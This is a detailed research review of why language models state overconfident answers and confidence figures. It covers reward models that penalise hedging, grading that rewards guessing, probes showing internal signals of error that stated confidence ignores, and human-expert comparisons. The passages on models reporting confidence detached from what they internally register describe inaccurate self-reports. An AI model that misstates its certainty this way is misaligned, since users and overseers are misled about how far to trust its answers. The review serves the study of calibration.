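The human choices used to train that reward model showed a much weaker preference against hedging. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the answers that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected answers, so the raters favoured plain statements rather than certainty as such.

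Even the small difference in how raters treated hedged answers may not come from a dislike of doubt. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in existing answers and did not compare hedged and plain versions of the same answer. Their figures show that models hedge more when they are wrong, so raters may have rejected some hedged answers because those answers were worse. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to score hedged answers lower even when they are right.

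Later experiments did hold the answer constant. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, the OpenAssistant one and four newer ones, most of them close to the best available. They took right and wrong answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some. A good reward model should rank the answers in this order:

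1. right and plain
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and plain

All five reward models incorrectly preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Hedging the right answer also made them less likely to choose it over a wrong one, cutting their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues measured how each reward model's internal activity differed between hedged and plain versions of the same answers, then subtracted that difference. The penalty for hedging shrank in all five models, while their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. This suggests that much of the bias is a response to wording, separate from how the models assess correctness.

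Fein and colleagues did not examine whether chatbots trained with these reward models pick up the bias, but *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) provides some evidence on this. It found that reward models favoured high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer, and that chatbots trained on human preferences tended to express too much confidence. Adjusting the rewards to correct for this reduced the chatbots' calibration error and left their performance about the same, which is good evidence that the rewards cause at least part of the overconfidence.

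However, reward models can also favour answers that are not definite. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models and found that they preferred vague statements and jargon more often than people did. An answer can be vague without expressing doubt. For example, "Many factors affect the heart's rhythm" claims very little but contains no hedge, so a reward model that marks down "I'm not sure" may still give it a high score.

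### Do reward models prefer cheerful answers?

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost no relationship, in a set of human choices between answers, between how positive an answer's wording was and whether people chose it. The correlation was 0.017, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so positive wording accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in people's choices. For politeness, the correlation was −0.007. This suggests that training does not reward enthusiasm, since upbeat answers would then be expected to win more comparisons.

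An average over all kinds of questions could hide an effect on some of them. People might prefer good news about their health but dislike cheerfulness in a reply about a software fault, and these preferences would partly cancel out. The researchers also point out that features with little effect on their own can matter in combination. Still, the result counts against the idea that raters reward an upbeat tone in every context.

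*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that reward models gave higher scores to positive words than to negative ones. In eight of ten models, scores also differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. But the prompt asked for the "greatest thing ever", so positive words were better answers. A prompt asking for the result of a clinical trial would be a better test of whether reward models favor enthusiasm.

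User ratings helped push GPT-4o towards flattery in April 2025, but none of these studies tested whether people also prefer exaggerated accounts of research.

### More confidence in its own answers

Another source of overconfidence appears only when someone asks a chatbot how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that all six assistants they tested stated higher confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

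The average gap depended on how the researchers measured confidence:

- 15.8 points when they used the token probability of "true" after asking whether the answer was correct
- 18.1 points when they asked for a percentage
- 26.8 points when they asked for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers

The study's headline result of up to 26% more confidence comes from the last figure. The gaps for individual models varied much more, from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B when asked for a percentage to 46 points for Qwen3 30B on the scale of phrases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also had gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

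Only one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers appeared as the user's, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the assistant's.

Sycophancy would make a model more confident in the user's answers, not its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. That would be reasonable if the model had actually produced the answer, but the researchers attributed all four options to it in turn, including answers it would never have given. The gap in confidence was smaller on questions without listed options, at 7.5 to 19.6 points.

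As a remedy, they propose that after getting an answer from a chatbot, the user present the question and answer together, as if the answer were the user's own, and ask how likely it is to be right. On MMLU this reduced the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on the method, and it requires no new training. However, it improves only the confidence figure. The original answer is still worded firmly, and most people never ask the second question.

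### Which explanation fits which error?

Binary grading explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it sounds sure. A test that checks only the answer gives "3 July" and "3 July, but I'm guessing" the same mark, so a developer who cared only about test scores would have no reason to add or remove the caveat. Training with reward models that give lower scores to hedged answers discourages the caveat. It also encourages guessing, because "I don't know" is the strongest hedge.

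Neither explanation accounts well for overstatement. The tests that Kalai and colleagues surveyed mostly mark short answers, code or solutions to problems, not whether a summary is faithful to its source. A bias against hedges might lead a model to drop "the study suggests" from a summary, but nobody has shown this, because the experiments on reward models used questions with short answers. The training text may also contribute. The proof about base models assumes that this text has no errors, which isn't true of real text. If news reports and press releases exaggerate research, a base model that imitates them well will exaggerate too.

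But the training text can't easily explain why LLaMA 3.3 broadened the cautious claims in medical abstracts so much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, since both developers presumably trained their models on large, overlapping parts of the internet. Differences in post-training seem a more likely cause, but the developers have not released enough detail to confirm this.

The hallucination rate of Google's models recently fell to 4% in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, which also points to post-training. Rare facts are no more common than before, so these models must have become much more likely to abstain when they don't know one. This supports Kalai and colleagues' claim that hallucination is avoidable.

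Model size is an alternative explanation. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that on a different test, by Fan and colleagues, the hallucination rate fell from 85% for the smallest GPT-5 model to 72% for GPT-5 itself and 54% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Anthropic's larger models also did better than its smaller ones. Larger models have learned more facts, so they have fewer gaps to fill with guesses. But small models can abstain too, and the tiny LFM3-1.7B seldom guesses. Kalai and colleagues point out that recognizing its limits can be easier for a small model. If it can't understand Māori, it can say so, while a model that understands a little has to judge whether it understands enough to answer.

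The fall is harder to reconcile with their view that a few special tests of hallucination cannot change much while the main tests reward guessing. Artificial Analysis' test is one such test, and it deducts a point for each wrong answer. If Google trained its models to do well on it, or on something similar, then the right incentive on one test was enough to cause the fall. Google may equally have acted because customers complained about false answers. If so, test scores matter less than the theory assumes.

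## Does the model have an internal signal that it is guessing?

Most of the models that researchers have been able to examine have an internal signal that differs between right and wrong answers and predicts errors better than the model's stated confidence. The main exception is when a familiar association leads the model to a wrong answer, because that error looks much the same inside the model as a correct answer.

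If a model has an internal signal that it is guessing but its answers don't reflect it, the fault is in its reporting. That may be easier to correct than the absence of a signal, because a model without one would need new information before its answers could express doubt accurately.

### Token probabilities on medical questions

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026). Models were much weaker then, and post-training has since made token probabilities less well calibrated, but they can still help separate right answers from wrong ones.

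In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model chose a lettered option and stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and they recorded the token probability of the chosen letter. They compared the two signals by AUROC, which is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one and 0.5 if the signal is no better than chance.

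Stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.70, and token probability between 0.70 and 0.87. Token probability did better in all nine models, including these four:

| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Suppose a doctor uses Llama 3.1 70B and rechecks every answer that falls below a cut-off. With the best cut-off for stated confidence, she would recheck 28% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. With the best cut-off for token probability, which was 99%, she would recheck 90% of the wrong answers and 34% of the right ones. She would therefore recheck even an answer with a token probability of 95%. The token probabilities overstated how likely the answers were to be right, but answers with lower probabilities were more likely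 to be wrong.

The signal was weaker on licensing questions from mainland China, where the AUROC of token probability was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because they did not provide token probabilities at the time. According to *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), most leading models still don't provide them to outside developers.

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result on a different task. They asked six open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to name the word that fits a definition. The models' stated confidence predicted their success no better than chance. Signals computed from the models themselves did predict success, and two of these were available before a model had written anything.

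### Two directions in the model's activity

Researchers who have a copy of a model can examine the activity that produces its output, as well as the token probabilities in the output itself. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, a few thousand in a small model. A direction is a set of weights, one for each number, that reduces the list to a single score. If the list is (2, 1, 4) and the weights are (0.5, −1, 0.25), the score is (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + (0.25 × 4) = 1. Researchers fit the weights to examples so that the score predicts something of interest, and call the result a probe.

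Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity of small Llama, Qwen and Mistral models before they began their replies. They fitted one probe to this activity to predict how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

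The researchers then compared the two sets of weights, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

The cosine is 1 for two identical directions, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. On a map, for example, north and north-east have a cosine of 0.71. The cosine between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence stayed below 0.04 in every layer. A cosine of 0.04 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees, so moving the activity along one direction hardly changes the score on the other.

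This is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and probes with quite different weights can produce similar scores. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions for stated confidence and ten for accuracy, and tested the effect of deleting each set. Deleting the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer. Deleting the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99%. These results are much better evidence that the model's stated confidence makes little use of the information about accuracy.

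When Miao and Ungar used another method to find the directions, the cosine rose to 0.26 if the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, but fell as low as −0.63 if it also asked for a solution. In the second case, activity typical of high confidence pointed away from accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this contamination by reasoning. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activity before the model had reasoned about anything, so the request for both tasks seems to have been enough to cause the change.

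They used the two directions to correct the stated confidence by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activity while it writes:

new activity = old activity + α × confidence direction.

A higher α makes the model state higher confidence. On mathematics problems, Mistral 7B stated an average of 65% without steering, 23% with α at −0.75 and 99% with α at 0.75. The correction works like this:

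1. The accuracy probe predicts the model's chance of solving a problem, say 40%.
2. The researchers look up the value of α at which the model states 40% on average.
3. They apply that α while the model states its confidence, and leave the model alone in a separate run in which it solves the problem.

This reduced the calibration error from 15 to 4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35 to 3 for Mistral 7B, and from 36 to 11 for Qwen2.5-7B. Token probabilities would have been a poor substitute, because their calibration error on these problems was 68 to 75 points.

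Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain the information but do not report it. The steering does not prove this, because the probe supplies the right figure and the steering only makes the model repeat it. A developer could instead show users the probe's figure directly. *Not One Belief* (2026) also points out that a probe can learn a task from its training examples, so the patterns it finds may reveal little about what the model itself represents.

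The accuracy probe may also be detecting hard questions, since it makes its prediction before the model answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity early in the reasoning added little to comparisons across questions after controlling for their difficulty. That activity still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, so difficulty is not the whole explanation.

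### The components that raise stated confidence

If stated confidence does not come from the information about accuracy, something else must produce it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source in two models with about 3 billion parameters each, from the Qwen and Llama families. In one case, they asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model answered "architect" and stated its confidence. They then replaced the answer in the conversation with the correct one, "politician", and had the model state its confidence again. They focused on cases where confidence dropped sharply even though the new answer was correct.

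They compared the activity in the two versions and ranked the model's components by how much each contributed to the higher confidence. The components were attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and processing blocks, which transform the information at each token. Most of the influential components were in the middle and later layers. In the Qwen model, eight of the top ten were the same on all three sets of questions.

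A ranking of this kind can pick out components that are merely active at the same time, so the researchers tested whether these ones caused the high confidence:

- They kept the 3,000 most important connections between components, out of more than 500,000, and disabled the rest. About 70% or more of the model's preference for high confidence figures remained, and keeping further connections raised this to over 85%.
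- They disabled only those 3,000 connections, and 74% to 79% of the preference disappeared.
- They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity from the version with the changed answer. Some components reduced the preference a lot. Several early ones in the Llama model had no effect, so they probably only pass the signal along.
- They weakened the top ten components on all the questions, including those the model had answered correctly. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best settings cut the calibration error from 49 to 11 points for Qwen and from 57 to 2 for Llama. The improvement on MMLU's multiple-choice questions was smaller, from 28 to 19 and from 17 to 7.

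Together these tests are good evidence of cause, but the fall in Llama's calibration error to 2 points overstates how well the correction worked. A milder setting left the error at 6 points but gave a better Brier score, 0.146 instead of 0.161. Besides calibration, the Brier score rewards higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones, so the stronger setting achieved its lower calibration error partly by making the confidence figures less informative.

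Confidence fell about as much when Zhao and colleagues instead replaced "architect" with "priest", which is wrong, or "board game", which is not an occupation. The components therefore raise confidence in the answer the model originally gave, whether or not it is right. However, the researchers had selected cases in which the right answer lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, the ten most influential components were all different. Even these small models may therefore have some components that respond to a better answer.

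Larger models seem to assess their answers more thoroughly. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the company's Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence as it finishes an answer, before anyone asks for it. The model stores the result at the line break after the answer and retrieves it when asked to rate its confidence. When the researchers copied the activity at that line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed.

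This stored assessment reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the stored activity explained 38%. Stated confidence identified right answers nearly as well as token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later keep its answer or abstain than whether the answer was right. Users take "95%" as the chance that the answer is true, but it may be a better measure of how firmly the model will stick to that answer.

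### When a name seems familiar

Models also need some signal to decide whether to answer at all. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company's researchers identified features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how they affect one another. When someone asks which sport a person plays, the process is roughly this:

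1. Any question to the assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Declining is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen that push.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the other two groups. The model then answers "Basketball".

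To test this account, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. The model then named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the same features while asking about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty.

The mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. In an example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a user asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and Claude named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they held back the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about Josh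 Batson, a less famous researcher.

Familiarity is a reasonable proxy for knowledge when a person is very famous or very obscure, since a model has usually learned Jordan's sport and nothing about Batkin. It is unreliable for people the model has learned only a little about, and there it can lead the model to invent a plausible answer and state it firmly.

The evidence for this mechanism comes from a few hand-picked questions. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. Anthropic says the features it found are only part of the mechanism.

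*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports the general idea. The researchers had two small models complete 12,293 factual sentences and sorted the errors into two kinds. In some, the wrong answer had no particular link with the name in the sentence, as when a model writes that the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland. Others came from a strong association between the name and the wrong answer, as when a model writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. To separate the two, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence. They counted an error as an association if the blocking changed the model's prediction more than it did, on average, for correct answers.

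The table shows how well two signals in Llama 3 8B distinguished each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | AUROC for errors without a strong association | AUROC for errors from an association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the model's activity | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Token probability was useless for detecting errors from associations, and the probe was not much better. Training the model to decline also worked less well on these errors. The model learned to decline only 33% of new questions that led to them, compared with 82% of new questions that led to the other kind of error.

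Errors from associations made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects. Since people probably ask more about well-known subjects, these errors, which are the hardest to detect, may be more common in everyday use than in tests full of obscure facts.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models can be highly certain of a false answer even when they have the correct knowledge. Xia and colleagues, for example, asked Qwen2.5-72B what to call the belief that countries should manage their foreign relations independently, without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. But it picked the right word, "unilateralism", from a list of four, and produced it 20 times out of 20 when told the first letter was "u". A user who checked the answer by repeating the original question would have been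 wrongly reassured.

### Do these findings apply to the leading models?

Most of the work on internal activity used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, because researchers need a copy of a model to examine it and small models take less computing power to run. Claude 3.5 Haiku, now several generations old, is the only commercial model whose internal activity these studies examined. Most of the questions were short and had one right answer. None of the studies tested whether a model that exaggerates the results of a medical trial has an internal signal that it is exaggerating.

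The gap between internal signals and stated confidence may be smaller in larger models. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.55, while the best probe of its activity reached 0.84. The much larger Gemma 3 27B scored 0.71 for stated confidence on questions from the same collection, though the prompts differed, so size may not explain all of the improvement. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, still had a gap of 0.17 between stated confidence and token probability on the medical questions.

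More recent models can report at least some of their internal signal about whether an answer is right. On the private test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence was far more informative than a constant figure would have been. The model must therefore have had an internal signal that separated many of its right answers from its wrong ones.

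## How do these errors differ from those of human experts?

Human experts are often overconfident too. In studies that asked people and models the same questions, some models judged their own accuracy better than people did, and others much worse. Most of these studies tested members of the public rather than experts, and used models from 2023 to early 2025.

Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make different kinds of errors than people do. People make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often say "I don't know". A model's mistakes, they say, are spread fairly evenly across all subjects, and it states them as confidently as its right answers. It might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. Their essay gives no data for this, and other researchers' results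 support only parts of it.

### Do models make mistakes at random?

Models' error rates vary widely by subject and level. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave three models multiple-choice science questions at high school, college and expert level. GPT-4o answered 95% of the high school biology questions correctly, but 35% of the expert-level chemistry questions. Questions meant to be harder for people were not always harder for the models. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 49% on high school physics and 52% on college physics.

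Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, checked whether people and models fail on the same items, and the answer depended on the task:

- In a drawing game like Pictionary, players guess what a sketch depicts. The words that people found hard were mostly the ones ChatGPT got wrong too, with a correlation of 0.87 between their accuracy on each word.
- One set of trivia questions asked, for example, whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. People's accuracy on each question had no reliable relationship with that of any of the four models (correlations of 0.05 to 0.21).
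- Another set asked about life at an unnamed American university, such as which sports team had higher grades. Here the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.71.

Each correlation is based on only 20 to 30 items. Still, a user's own sense of difficulty seems to predict a model's mistakes well on some tasks and not at all on others. Schneier and Sanders are right that people can't always predict these mistakes by analogy with their own, though they are wrong that the mistakes are evenly spread.

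### Do human experts know when they may be wrong?

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed American programmes in which weather forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for high and low temperatures, and concluded that forecasters could do so reliably. Weather forecasting is unusually well suited to this, since a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained.

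Doctors may learn only much later that a diagnosis was wrong, or may never learn it. *Bold and Wrong*, from CRICO, the company that insures Harvard-affiliated doctors and hospitals, describes a 2013 study in which Meyer and colleagues asked 118 American doctors to diagnose two easier and two harder written cases. The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a scale of 0 to 10. If those ratings mean roughly 72% and 64%, the doctors were overconfident by 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

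The doctors' results are as bad as most of those for language models. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 60 points between high school biology and expert-level chemistry, while its calibration error rose from 3 points to 49. If it was overconfident throughout the chemistry questions, its average confidence there was still about 83%, roughly 8 to 14 points lower than in biology. The doctors' accuracy fell by 50 points and their confidence by 8. But the objection to hard tests of models also applies to the doctors' test, because Meyer and colleagues chose two of the cases for their difficulty.

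The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts is the best-known evidence against expert judgment. According to a review on the Iowa City Public Library's *Superforecasting* page, he analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. About 15% of the events they said had little or no chance of happening did happen. Tetlock also found that specialists predicted no better in their own field than people from outside it. This counts against Schneier and Sanders's view, which implies that experts make fewer errors well inside the edge of their knowledge.

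But the experts did better than their reputation suggests. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that reuses Tetlock's data, describes his findings as complex and says that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The 15% figure is also hard to interpret, because an expert who meant a one-in-ten chance by "little chance" was not far off, while one who meant "impossible" was badly wrong. Many of the questions took one to five years to resolve, so the experts had few opportunities to learn from their mistakes.

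In a forecasting tournament on world events, Mellers et al. (2014) found that forecasters became better calibrated if they were trained in probability, worked in teams, or joined a team of the best performers.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* is one of the few direct comparisons with experts. Neuroscientists and models had to tell the real summary of a study from a version with altered results, and both were right more often when they were more confident. The paper calls both "calibrated" for this reason, but the result doesn't show that their confidence matched their accuracy. The researchers calculated the models' confidence from the probabilities they assigned to the two texts, not from their stated confidence, which is often less informative.

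### Are models equally sure of right and wrong answers?

On some tests, large language models are nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. *Performance of the Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o on 237 questions from China's nursing licence exam. The model rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 on 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. A nurse who rechecked only the answers with lower ratings would recheck five, four of them wrong, and miss the other 67 errors.

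People's confidence can be just as uninformative. On the trivia questions about popular culture, Cash and colleagues found that people's confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which means it distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones no better than chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 0.65, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did no better than people, at 0.48. In the drawing game, where a player can often see that a guess fits, people scored 0.79 and ChatGPT 0.76.

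*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that models are more overconfident than people. The researchers used a computer to combine facts from Wikidata, a public database, into yes-or-no questions that a model was unlikely to have seen in training. Five models answered 10,000 questions, and people recruited online each answered ten from a subset of 2,000.

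| Who answered | Right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 points |
| OpenAI o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 points |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points |

The models' confidence was too high by about 20 to 60 percentage points, although three of them were nearly as accurate as the people and o1 was more accurate. People also admitted ignorance far more readily. In nearly 35% of their answers, they put their chance of being right at 50%, which amounts to "I don't know" on a yes-or-no question.

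However, the questions may have been unfair to the models. Random guessing would get half of them right, so GPT-3.5's score of 35% suggests that something in the questions systematically misled it. Sun and colleagues generated them with a method first developed to expose false statements by language models, so the questions may be more likely to mislead models than people.

The researchers also found that the gap between models and people widened as confidence fell. When GPT-4o stated 100% confidence, it was right about 80% of the time, much like people who were completely sure (81%). But each 10-point drop in its confidence went with a drop of about 26 points in accuracy, compared with about 5 points for people:

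| Stated confidence | GPT-4o's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 54% | 76% |

The slopes that the researchers estimated imply that, at 90% confidence, GPT-4o was overconfident by 36 percentage points and people by 14. People who gave themselves a 50% chance of being right were right 54% of the time, so they were slightly underconfident. Llama 3.2 was the only model whose overconfidence did not grow as its confidence fell.

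Sun and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with the least skill to overrate themselves the most. The results also allow a less damning interpretation, because GPT-4o's confidence did distinguish better answers from worse ones, though it compressed a wide range of accuracy into a narrow range of high numbers. A user who knew this could treat "90%" on these questions as little better than a coin toss. The distinction was still rough, since confidence explained only 7% of the variation in whether GPT-4o's answers were right.

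People who don't know this can pick up the model's overconfidence. In a second experiment, participants answered a question, saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own. Seeing the model's answer made them 5.6 to 7 points more accurate. Their overconfidence, initially about 4 points, also rose by 4.2 points, or by 7.6 if they saw the model's stated confidence as well.

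The harm came mainly from answers for which the model stated a confidence of 80% to 90%. These didn't make people more accurate, but raised their overconfidence by 13 points even when they saw only the answer. Answers with a stated confidence above 90% raised accuracy by about 10 points and hardly changed overconfidence.

### Estimating one's own score

Cash and colleagues also tested how accurately people and models estimate their own scores after finishing a task. In the drawing game and both sets of trivia questions, they did a few practice items with feedback, predicted their score, did the main round without feedback, and then estimated how many they had got right. The people were paid participants from the recruitment site Prolific, and the models repeated each task 30 or 100 times. The table gives average results for two of the tasks.

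| Task | Player | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings (out of 20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Popular culture (out of 22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
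| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

On the drawings, Gemini predicted 10.03 right answers out of 20, got 0.93, and then estimated that it had got 14.40. ChatGPT also raised its estimate afterward, although it had scored slightly less than it predicted.

People lowered their estimates on all three tasks, but this isn't quite the same as learning how well they had done. Their estimates for the drawings became more accurate because they had started out overconfident. On the popular culture questions, their first estimate was almost exactly right, and they lowered it to 9.7, below the 11 that blind guessing would earn. They may have lowered their estimates only because they found the questions hard.

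Some of the models also adjusted their estimates, as people did. Claude 3.5 Haiku lowered its estimate on both sets of trivia questions and got closer to its real score each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got closer on popular culture, by raising an estimate that had been too low. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article by Bittel published by the researchers' own university, reports instead that only the humans appeared able to adjust.

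Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons of how accurately people and models estimated their own scores. The models were more accurate in 13, equally accurate in four and less accurate in seven. The results depended largely on the developer. The two Claude models were more accurate than people in all eight of their comparisons, while ChatGPT and Gemini were more accurate in five and less accurate in seven.

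Some of the models' most accurate confidence estimates came from forecasts. When predicting nine winners at the 2024 Oscars, people got 3.65 right on average and estimated 4.29, while Gemini got 6.13 right and estimated 6.13. Over nine weeks of American football games, ChatGPT-3.5 estimated that 67.1% of its predictions would be right, and 66.4% were. People were slightly underconfident on the same task, and Google's Bard overestimated its accuracy by 9 percentage points. Gemini's exact match on the Oscars is weaker evidence of good calibration than it appears, because all 15 of its attempts concerned the same nine awards, and one surprise winner would have changed its average.

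In an interview for the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Oppenheimer suggests that people lower their estimates when some models don't because people can tell whether a task felt easy or hard, a feeling models appear to lack. However, research on models' internal activity shows that several models do have an internal signal that differs between right and wrong answers, so the problem may be that they make little use of it when estimating a total score.

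Answering the questions may itself raise a model's confidence. Xu and colleagues tested this with a method they call answer-free confidence estimation. In one request, the model answers ten questions by giving only the letters. In a separate request, it reads the same ten questions and estimates how many it could get right, without answering them. The researchers compared this with a single request for both the answers and the estimate. The average calibration error fell for all three models:

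| Model | Answers and estimate together | Estimate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 25 points | 15 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 39 points | 14 points |
| GPT-4o | 18 points | 13 points |

(These averages come from the results for each subject. The paper's own averages for Claude and GPT-4o appear to have changed places.)

The improvement was largest on hard questions. On college biology, where Llama and Claude got about 90% right, their calibration error rose to 17 points, presumably because their estimates were now too low. The method also gives one figure for ten questions, so a user can't use it to identify which answer to check.

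Xu and colleagues found that models stated lower confidence when told to answer as a layman and higher confidence when told to answer as an expert, although their accuracy stayed about the same. Their stated confidence also followed stereotypes about race, sex and age. For example, it was lower when they were given the role of a woman. A model that imitates a layman's doubts is arguably doing what the user asked, but its stated confidence then reflects the character rather than how likely its answers are to be correct.

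Xu and colleagues conclude that models' confidence varies less with difficulty than people's does. Their human data came from a 2008 experiment with different questions, so the comparison is loose. The confidence of the doctors in Meyer's study also varied very little with difficulty.

### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) is one of the few studies that compare recent models with human experts. Since 2011, the University of Chicago's Clark Center has asked leading economists whether they agree with statements about economic policy, and how confident they are on a scale of 1 to 10. Gürdal and Torul put 885 of these statements to 15 models and counted an answer as accurate if it matched the economists' most common vote. They treated a confidence of 7 out of 10 as 70%.

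| Who answered | Average confidence | Matched the most common vote | Overconfidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58% | 52% | 5 points | 22 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 64% | 4 points | 6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 59% | 6 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 61% | 19 points | 19 points |
| Grok 4.1 | 84% | 45% | 39 points | 39 points |

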